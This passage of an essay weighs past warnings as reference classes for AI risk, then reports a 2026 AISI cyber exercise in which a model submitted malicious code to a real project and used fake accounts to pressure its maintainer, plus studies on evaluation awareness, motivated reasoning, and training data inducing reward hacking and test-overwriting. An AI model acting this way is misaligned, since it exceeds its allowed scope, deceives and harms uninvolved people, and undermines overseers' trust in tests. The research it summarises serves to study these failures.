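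The length of the delay depended a good deal on whether anyone investigated. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) found that misplaced certainty about the absence of harm had delayed action in most of its 14 case studies. It too covers hazards chosen because they were well known, so it gives no base rate either. But it illustrates how easily people with good reasons to doubt a danger can dismiss the need to investigate it. Blackett was entitled to think that Szilard's chain reaction would probably come to nothing, but that did not make testing the elements a waste of £2,000, a tiny sum compared with what was at stake if Szilard was right. The Surgeon General's committee understood this, and asked for more research even though it had found no reason for a ban.

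If we count Wells as right despite his mistakes about the volcanoes and the world government, we should be equally generous to people whose warnings we find silly. A stricter test is whether people who acted on the main claim would have done better than people who ignored it. The islanders who ran to the hills pass easily, as would a government that had kept lead out of petrol in 1925. It is much less clear what a reader in 1914 who believed every word of *The World Set Free* could usefully have done.

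## Which past cases are comparable with AI?

In one count of past warnings, none had proved right, while in another nearly nine in ten had, largely because the researchers counted different things. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises when we can classify something in several ways and its probability changes with the classification (Hájek, *The reference class problem is your problem too*, 2007).

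Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, borrow an example from other philosophers. A thousand people are at a rodeo, and only ten of them paid to get in. Ten of the thousand are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid. Three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian former scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent based on the whole crowd, 33 per cent based on the Canadians, and 10 per cent based on the scouts. Looking only at Canadian former scouts doesn't help, because Alfred is the only one.

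This problem affects people who define a probability as a frequency in some group, and Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main accounts of probability, including the account that treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, also points out that choosing the right class is circular. The choice seems to depend on all the relevant evidence, but it is unclear what counts as relevant until we have some probabilities.

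Like Alfred, AI belongs to several groups with different records. It is a new technology, a product that companies race to sell, a possible weapon, the subject of a prediction of doom, and something that may become cleverer than we are. AI is the only case that fits all five descriptions.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when there are many predictions to make. If an insurer has two models that disagree about thousands of customers, it can wait a year, see which of those customers died, and correct the model that did worse. This method doesn't help with a single case.

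### A quarrel that began in 2005

In October 2005, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started a discussion on the Extropians email list with *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005). He passed on a claim by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo that if people use the inside and outside views with equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Hanson wondered whether we overestimate technical change because we take the inside view and imagine how an innovation will come about, when we should take the outside view and look at how long similar ones took.

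Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to give an outside view of when it would arrive. He accepted the method where the comparison class is obvious, as in Kahneman's story about a team that expected to write a school curriculum in about two years. One member knew that similar teams had needed at least seven years, if they finished at all, and the work ended up taking eight.

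Hanson suggested a class for AI anyway, made up of predicted events that somebody described as unlike anything before. He suggested counting how many of them happened. Yudkowsky objected that when Hanson made up this class, he already had a good idea of what he would find. He asked why Hanson didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N instead. He also thought that whoever collected the cases would remember the ones that suited their thesis. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

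Nobody seems to have collected Hanson's cases. They would include both Szilard's prediction of a nuclear chain reaction and predictions of the Second Coming, so the base rate would depend heavily on how many prophets the collector included.

Three years later, Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) used a different class of cases, perhaps four occasions when growth suddenly sped up: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, about 600 million, 2 million, 10,000 and 200 years ago respectively. Hanson inferred from these that another jump might be overdue and that the economy would then double every week to month. He did not expect one AI in a basement to take over the world, because the advantage of going first seemed to have shrunk with each jump. Britain started the Industrial Revolution, for example, but gained little on the rest of Western Europe. A reader replied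 that farming and factories are easy to copy, whereas a company can keep an AI system's code secret on its own servers.

Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which Plato reasons that death is like sleep, and that our souls must therefore live on in Hades. Hanson objected in *Parsing The Parable* (2008) that he had never called his outside view the only one or the best. He added that a lack of similar cases is no reason to prefer the inside view, because that lack also makes it harder to know which details matter.

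Four cases are very few, and Hanson was unsure of the oldest. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he called our ability to identify the eras before humans "very speculative". *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) makes a more basic objection, that the jumps have no common cause and that we can already roughly explain each one by what was going on at the time. One reader doubted this in the comments, suggesting that the later jumps might all have come from changes in how innovations spread. When asked whether a new trove of documents about the Industrial Revolution would change our view of the origins of farming, the reader replied that a large enough trove might. If the reader is right, Hanson's cases form a better reference class than they seem to.

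### taw's serve and Yudkowsky's return

In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw applied the outside view to some subjects popular on the site, including the "singularity", which Yudkowsky usually takes to mean Good's intelligence explosion. taw placed it among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and said this class was huge and had a success rate of zero.

Other users pointed out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world. This doesn't quite refute taw, who was counting predictions, because a new world that nobody foresaw isn't a successful prediction. But the count depends heavily on how the class is worded. If the class is "beliefs that technology will transform how people live", anyone who believed this in 1800 was right.

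Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, reviewed the experiments that had made the outside view well regarded. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they usually finished such work, they said one day before, so they would have predicted better by relying on that answer and thinking no further. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after already drawing many, because the next essay was as similar to the past essays as those were to each other. Beliefs in a new world are not similar in this way, and an experiment on homework can't show that we should stop thinking about them.

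He called the alternative "reference class tennis" and gave his own example to show how easy it is. He grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and concluded that people who expect things to carry on much as before will look "pathetically overconservative". Whatever happens, somebody will have a class that fits: the origin of life if one system shoots ahead, the start of farming if the whole economy speeds up, or the apocalypse predicted in the Book of Daniel if nothing happens.

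Hanson complained in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He thought inside and outside views differ by degree, and the important question is how well grounded each side's abstractions are. An outside view uses categories that many people have already found useful, such as economic growth, while an inside view of AI uses newer ideas, such as recursive self-improvement, and longer chains of inference. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to check how well such ideas had worked for others who tried to use them. Yudkowsky wanted them both to drop the labels and list the events themselves, because he thought they would then learn very little about AI from the invention of farming.

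Yudkowsky was right that the experiments taw relied on studied a different kind of problem, but Hanson's demand is harder to meet. For unprecedented events, Yudkowsky recommends a "weak" inside view, which means reasoning about causes to reach loose conclusions, and only when the support heavily favors one side. He later became nearly certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which seems like more confidence than such a method can justify.

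Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, argues that the outside view works best when the past cases have a causal structure like that of the new one, and the inside view when we understand the causes well and have few such cases. His example is the speed of a single computer processor, which had risen for decades. On the outside view, speeds would keep rising. An inside view based on physics suggested that heat would stop the rise in about 2005, and speeds did stall in 2004.

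A reader suspected that this was hindsight. Muehlhauser already had a researcher going through the chip industry's old forecasts for another project, and the researcher later posted the findings. The forecasts had described the obstacles well in advance and dated them accurately. But even with good physics, the inside view gave only a warning. The researcher found people who had warned that progress might stall but nobody who had predicted that it would, and the industry's own targets stayed far too optimistic for years.

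### What counts as an outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop saying "outside view". He had noticed them using it for trend lines, expert surveys, gut feelings about probability, and the sense that a claim was too weird to be true. He felt that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The other uses gained credibility from a reputation that reference classes had earned.

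In the argument from recurrence, people can mistake the remark "AI doom sounds like a cult" for a base rate, even when the speaker hasn't counted any cults. The remark may still be a fair reason for suspicion.

Yudkowsky predicted that people who took Kokotajlo's advice would just say "reference class forecasting" and carry on as before. Others preferred Muehlhauser's earlier, smaller recommendation to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are several.

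A good reference class can also go out of date. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that AI has made many familiar base rates obsolete. If most start-ups fail when founders have to do everything themselves, that record may be a poor guide to how founders with AI agents will do. The post urges readers to be more ambitious than the old figures would justify. It doesn't discuss extinction, but someone worried about AI could use the same reasoning to set aside the reassuring record of earlier inventions.

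That conclusion would be premature. A changed cause makes an old base rate less reliable, but it doesn't show whether the new rate will be higher or lower. The post itself draws lessons about living through such a change from writing, the Industrial Revolution and computers, so even people who have abandoned one reference class seem to want another.

### Seven candidates

| Class | What it shares with AI | How it differs from AI as feared | What it roughly predicts |
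|---|---|---|---|
| Prophecies of the end of the world | A claim that everyone will die or that a new world is coming | Most give no physical cause that anyone can examine | Nothing will happen, though no survivor could record a success |
| Worries about new media, such as radio and comics | A popular invention and alarm about its effect on people | Radios and comics have no goals | Mild or disputed harm, then a new worry |
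| Health and environmental warnings | Scientists' warnings about profitable products | Lead doesn't resist removal | Often some real harm, nearly always far short of extinction |
| New weapons | Rival states and great destructive power | Their makers want them to be dangerous, and people decide when to use them | States build them and people die, but humanity has survived so far |
| A more capable species or society meeting a less capable one | A gap in ability between parties with different goals | The weaker side did not build the stronger one | The weaker side often loses control of its future and sometimes dies out |
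| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Uses in nearly every industry | They don't plan or act for themselves | Large gains, accidents and decades of adjustment |
| Jumps in economic growth | A possible sharp acceleration | People, or their ancestors, did the growing | Much faster growth, with no single winner |

Much of today's debate is about whether AI is more comparable to electricity or to another species. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in April 2025 that AI is a "normal" technology. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they complain that both utopians and pessimists treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks the fundamental question is whether AI is normal.

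*AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, says that two centuries of great inventions have not led to widespread job losses or social instability, though the handloom weavers are a possible counterexample. Unusually, it grants that this history is "much less reassuring" if AI really is a technology like none before, but it argues that AI is not so different. The historical record supports reassurance about AI only if that argument succeeds, and making the argument requires looking at how AI works.

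Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion about the related dispute over whether AI will transform society at all. They find that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about the history of technological change. One camp extrapolates from centuries of acceleration, and the other doubts that such curves continue. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal output as a model for progress in general, and he later concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. This one failure proves no more than the coffee case does, but it shows how much a person can extrapolate from a single trend. If Fisher and Severini are right, choosing a reference class can't settle the disagreement, because people disagree about which one to choose.

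The species row deserves as much suspicion as the prophecy row. The examples that come to mind are Neanderthals, who died out some 40,000 years ago after modern humans spread into Europe, and the peoples whom European empires conquered. But we tend to decide who was more capable after seeing who won. The Mongols conquered China, which was richer and ahead of them in most technologies. The Spaniards who took Mexico had help from smallpox and many thousands of local allies. Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army in 1896. A list that leaves out such cases is biased in the same way as a list that includes only unfounded panics.

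### Tests for a good class

We should choose a class of past cases before looking at how they turned out. This is difficult with famous cases, because we already know that comic books did little harm and that the Aztecs were conquered. One remedy is to write a description of the class and have someone who doesn't know what it is for collect the cases. Another is to use a list made for a different purpose.

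The past cases should also resemble the new case in whatever causes the outcome. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that the comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. The rule doesn't specify which differences matter, and cases that look very different can still share the relevant cause.

The class must be large enough, too. If none of n independent cases ended in catastrophe, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below

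3 ÷ n.

To get below 1 per cent in this way, we would need about 300 comparable cases without a catastrophe.

The more similar the cases in a reference class must be, the fewer there are. Roth and Tolbert imagine an insurer who wants to know whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. If everyone in her class must be identical to her, the class is empty. Each difference the insurer allows adds people to the class, but the insurer has to decide which differences to allow.

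General-purpose technologies do well on the first test, since economists have listed them for reasons unrelated to AI risk. One such list has 24 entries, none of which wiped out humanity. But by the statistical rule of three, zero cases in 24 gives an upper 95 per cent confidence limit of about 12.5 per cent (3 ÷ 24), so the record can't exclude a risk that most people would find appalling. The technologies on the list also lack goals of their own, which makes them less comparable with AI.

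New weapons share more of the causes, because states compete to build them and fear falling behind. But only a few, such as nuclear and biological weapons, could kill on a scale close to the one feared from AI. Jumps in economic growth also fall short of that scale. Encounters between species or societies are numerous and involve a gap in ability, but a researcher would have to sample them without favouring conquests. Even then, none of the weaker parties had designed and trained the stronger one, or could test it before releasing it. Sceptics will consider this difference decisive, while people worried about AI will reply that it helps only if the tests work.

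A sceptic can reasonably cite failed prophecies and media panics as evidence about people who predict doom, though they are not evidence about how AI systems behave. *The Outside View isn't magic* argues that outside views about human bias can hold across very different subjects and periods, because people are the common cause. For example, doctors were learned, respected and useless for most of history, which is a reason to ask respected experts in any field for a track record.

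For that purpose, however, the health and environmental warnings are a better comparison. They include warnings from scientists who gave reasons others could check, and researchers have counted dozens of them. They suggest that such scientists are right often enough to be worth listening to. But we can't use them to estimate how often warnings of extinction are right, because hardly any of them were about extinction.

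No class on the list passes all three tests for the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but several do better on a single step of the AI risk argument. The record of weapons is useful for judging whether rival states will slow down when a technology is dangerous. The record of well-funded engineering projects is useful for judging whether companies will succeed in building AI that outperforms people. Encounters between unequal societies are useful for judging whether the weaker side could keep control if there were a contest.

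### Is it better to average?

Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes and giving more weight to the more relevant ones. People do this when they choose a restaurant in an unfamiliar city by weighing online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own liking for Thai food. *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), by a forecaster with a strong record in prediction tournaments, also favours consulting many classes rather than relying on one.

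Averaging estimates from several reference classes is sensible when each class is plausibly relevant, and it avoids relying entirely on a bad one. But the result depends on choices that are easy to manipulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the estimated chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent based on prophecies, 5 per cent based on general-purpose technologies, and 50 per cent based on encounters between species. The simple average is 18 per cent. If we average the logarithms of the odds instead, as some forecasters prefer, we get 3.6 per cent. And if a sceptic splits the prophecies into Christian, Norse and Mayan ones and counts each as a class, the simple average falls from 18 per cent to 11 without any new evidence.

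Settling the classes, weights and method before anyone works out the answer would prevent the worst of this, but it would not make a class relevant if it had nothing in common with AI. Muehlhauser also prefers to speak of combining models rather than averaging them, because standard Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one model is correct. AI may spread like electricity, and rival states may seek it as they would a weapon, but it may resemble neither if it starts to pursue its own goals.

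He would then adjust the combined figure for what we know about the case. For example, someone who has just eaten miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour, should ignore the reviews and postpone going to the Thai restaurant.

Alfred's case shows how much such an adjustment can matter. The simple average of his three figures gives a 47 per cent chance that he sneaked into the rodeo. But only ten people paid, and they included nine scouts and two Canadians, so at least one of them must be a Canadian scout. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so he certainly paid.

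## Does the behaviour of present AI systems make the age of the fear irrelevant?

When Samuel Butler's letter appeared in 1863, nobody could check whether a clever machine would turn on people, because no such machine existed. For most of the time since, people judging the fear had only arguments, stories and the record of other warnings. Researchers can now give an AI system a difficult job, leave it to work, and read a log of what it did.

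A direct observation can outweigh almost any base rate. Suppose one roof in 500 leaks in a given month, and after heavy rain you find a puddle in the loft. If a puddle there is 1,000 times as likely when the roof leaks as when it doesn't, the odds of a leak rise from 1 to 499 to about 2 to 1. The fact that most roofs are sound is no reason to ignore the puddle, but you can't tell from a puddle whether the house is about to fall down.

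### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

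In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI's explanation is that it kept looking for ways to complete a hard task, and some of those it found involved deceiving people. AISI had also made this easier by leaving internet access on, switching off the filters that normally block hacking, and not telling the model to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because the model also targeted outsiders in runs where it had everything it needed.

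Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went beyond the exercise. This is better evidence than a collection of alarming anecdotes, because AISI also reported the runs in which nothing went wrong. But the nine runs were not all independent of each other. In one of them, the model left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

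### Did the model think it was a game?

During the July run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. Such a belief can be reasonable. In some of its own tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the real internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the belief explained the attack on the maintainer. A model working on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some runs they let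 the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could do no damage, and in others they stopped and asked it about the maintainer.

Once the summary contained about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the additions made no difference when it carried on with the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, although the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs. Three failures in 25 is a poor result for an instruction not to attack, though it would be a good one for most instructions.

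Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad reason that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but found no equally bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. In 12 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although Anthropic had released it in June 2026. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish a task, but they couldn't confirm this without more details of Anthropic's training.

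Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they answered that it would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question, since just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

### Are newer models better?

To see whether what happened in July was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

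| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 per cent | It rarely suspected a test of its alignment (2 per cent of runs) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 per cent | It stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 per cent | It ran out of working memory in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 per cent | It stated that its tool results were fabricated in 24 per cent of runs |
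| Claude Opus 5 | 1 per cent | It suspected a test of its alignment more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 per cent | The same |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 per cent | The same |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 per cent | It mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5. OpenAI's models did progressively worse from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the exercises to tempt them.

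Alignment here means whether a model acts as its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. A model that recognises a test of its alignment may behave well because of the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit the training. The problem has continued in later models. Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes what the model does.

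Anthropic described the model's behaviour in the July incident as severe, as Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). The incidents at AISI and in Anthropic's own tests had changed its view of the larger danger before it published its assessment in October. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low". The change is small, but Anthropic made it in response to something an AI system did, which is how beliefs about AI ought to change.

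Other tests have found less. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage research and found no confirmed cases. It was published in April, so the result doesn't cover Mythos 5 or newer models.

### How much of the AI risk argument has anyone observed?

The July test bears most directly on the claim that some AI systems will pursue goals in ways nobody intended. Andreessen objected that AI is not alive and so cannot want to harm anyone. He may be right about that, but the model did not need ill will to produce the malicious code and the group of fake strangers that the maintainer had to deal with.

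The evidence for a drive to gain power is much weaker. Mythos 5 acquired accounts because they might help with the task, which resembles, on a very small scale, the behaviour described in the theoretical argument. No model tried to break out of AISI's closed test environment or attack AISI's own systems. A system with a settled aim of escaping human control would presumably have been more likely to try.

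The test also can't show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system. People did stop it in July, though AISI warns that in several cases they succeeded narrowly, by being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped it without them.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that advanced systems will pursue their tasks by means we would never accept and, if they do, a 20 per cent chance that people will fail to stop them before a catastrophe. That gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the July test persuades this person to raise the first figure to 90 per cent, the total rises to 18 per cent. Even certainty about the first step would raise it only to 20 per cent. These figures are invented, but with any figures the total cannot exceed the probability of the second step, and only evidence about that step would change this limit.

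None of this depends on how long people have been afraid of machines. The logs from July would be just as worrying if *Frankenstein* and books like it had never been written, unless the model behaved as it did partly because of such books.

### The models have read the stories

A language model first learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to be a useful assistant. The pretraining text includes novels about rebellious robots, summaries of *The Terminator*, and many years of online argument about how AI might deceive people. A model may therefore learn what AI systems are supposed to be like from people who feared them.

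Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this worry in March 2025 in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*. He hypothesized that if a small part of the training text describes misaligned AI, it can make a model misaligned in the way described. He suggested that developers filter out such text or add more text about AI systems that behave well.

Earlier experiments had already shown that models can take on behaviour that their training data only describes. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, which answers in German. The descriptions contained no examples of its answers, but when the researchers prompted a model in English to answer as Pangolin, it could reply in German.

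In January 2025 a team at Anthropic tested behaviour closer to misconduct. The researchers trained models on invented documents which said that Claude often engages in "reward hacking", meaning that it gets a high score without doing what the task was for. Again, the documents described the behaviour without demonstrating it. The models became more likely to flatter users, and occasionally tried to overwrite the test meant to check their code. Standard further training removed the worst of this behaviour, but some milder effects remained.

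Both experiments added documents to an already trained model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The training texts differed in how much they discussed AI and what they said about it. Some included many extra documents, written for the experiment, in which AI systems behaved badly, while others included extra documents in which AI systems faced similar choices and behaved well. The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one.

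The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9 per cent, while extra documents about badly behaved AI increased it by a smaller amount. The differences shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers trained the models to be assistants.

This is good evidence that what people write about AI can affect how a model answers questions about its conduct, but weaker evidence that old stories are making today's models dangerous. Choosing at random between two actions would produce the misaligned one half the time, so 45 per cent may show that a small model trained on ordinary text chooses nearly at random, not that it has learned to favour misaligned actions. The models were also tiny by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was about 25 times as large.

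The replay of the July incident raises a more serious doubt, because Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the maintainer and attacked anyway. If a model's answers can differ so much from its conduct, a method that improves its answers to short questions may do little for its behaviour during three days of difficult work.

### Imitation or a means to an end?

Suppose a model resists being switched off during a test. According to the theoretical argument, it resists because it can't finish its task once switched off, which would be true of almost any task. Alternatively, it may be imitating the AI systems in the text it learned from. If so, it would resist even if the theory were wrong, so its resistance is weaker evidence for the theory.

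Some invented numbers illustrate how much weaker the evidence is if models copy stories. Suppose the behaviour has a 90 per cent chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and seeing the behaviour raises a 10 per cent belief in the theory to 50 per cent. But copying might raise the chance of seeing the behaviour when the theory is false to 60 per cent. The ratio would then be 1.5, and the same observation would raise the belief only to 14 per cent.

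A sceptic can fairly use this to undercut some of the evidence from tests, but it doesn't follow that the danger is imaginary. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can become true if it leads customers to withdraw their money. A customer who ignored the rumour because people are always spreading rumours about banks would still lose money.

If models do copy the stories, the age of the fear matters for a reason neither side usually considers. A long tradition of frightening stories would make misbehaviour slightly more likely, because it gives models more to copy. Mary Shelley could not have known anything about AI systems, but her novel could still be among the causes of what they do. Copied misbehaviour would also be easier to fix, because developers can add documents about well-behaved AI to the training text fairly cheaply, whereas nobody can change the fact that a system needs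 to be running to finish its work.

I doubt that fiction explains much of what happened in July. Mythos 5's conduct looks more like a real human attack than like anything in *R.U.R.* In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used free software package. Somebody calling himself Jia Tan had planted it after gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. Several other accounts, probably fake, had pressured the maintainer to accept help. Models learn from reports of such attacks too. If Mythos 5 was copying anyone, it may well have been copying human criminals, in which case the old fear of machines had little to do with its conduct.

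The differences between models support the same conclusion. All eight models in AISI's simulated exercises have presumably learned from text about *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, yet their rates of attack ranged from 0 to 60 per cent. That shared material can't explain the variation by itself. Later training must account for much of it, by encouraging bad behaviour in some models or suppressing it in others, unless the models that did well had recognised that they were being tested.

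Researchers could do several things to tell the two readings apart:

- **Remove the stories.** They could pretrain two large models on the same text, except that one set leaves out discussion of dangerous AI, and then give both the same training on long tasks. If both attack outsiders equally often, the stories are not the cause.
- **Make the bad behaviour useless.** A model that pursues a task should deceive people only when deception helps. A model that copies a character might do so when it gains nothing. When Mythos 5 abandoned an attack in the simulated exercises, it mostly cited practical obstacles, which fits the first description better.
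- **Change who the model is supposed to be.** If the model is playing the part of a rogue AI, it should behave better when the instructions describe it as a human contractor.
- **Measure it throughout training.** If attacks become more common while developers reward a model for finishing tasks, and its reading has not changed, the rewards are the likelier cause.

The last two tests are probably the easiest to run, though only a model's developer can run the last one. Future models will provide another test, because they will learn from text that includes many reports of what Mythos 5 did in July. If imitation is the main cause, they should be more likely to do the same, other things being equal.

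## How should forecasters discount or credit a recurring fear?

To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, forecasters have to combine the record of past warnings with evidence about the AI systems themselves. Even careful forecasters reach very different answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has measured how much their estimates differ and has begun to check their forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

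From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The other 89 were experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, discussed them again in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could earn money by persuading others.

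| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38 per cent | 3 per cent (AI experts) |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13 per cent | 12 per cent (AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1 per cent | 6 per cent |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

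The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been the most interested in extinction.

Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The effect was probably smaller for participants in the tournament, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. But the difference between 0.38 and 3 per cent looks less impressive given how much a question's format can change the answers.

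### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up study designed partly to test this. In April and May 2023, the study brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried participants, mostly people who studied AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Participants read, argued online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views.

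The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people left or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried participants' median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to pay attention. Only one of the six mentioned a base rate, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Each side could summarize the other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well.

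Both sides used base rates, but different ones. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, and one cited the millennium bug as a case where theory had little to do with what happened. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans reached their continents. They also trusted arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, and several thought AI would change the world too much for base rates to help much.

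One worried participant explained that the two sides multiplied different probabilities. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gives a small chance of extinction. Worried people list the things that must go right and multiply those, which gives a small chance of survival. Both calculations are valid if the probabilities are right, but each makes it easy to overlook unlisted ways of reaching the outcome.

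Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. Most of the sceptics were therefore not complacent about AI.

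### How the forecasts have done

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in a tournament on existential risk. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that almost all the forecasters did badly on the AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
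|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Scores on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Scores on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
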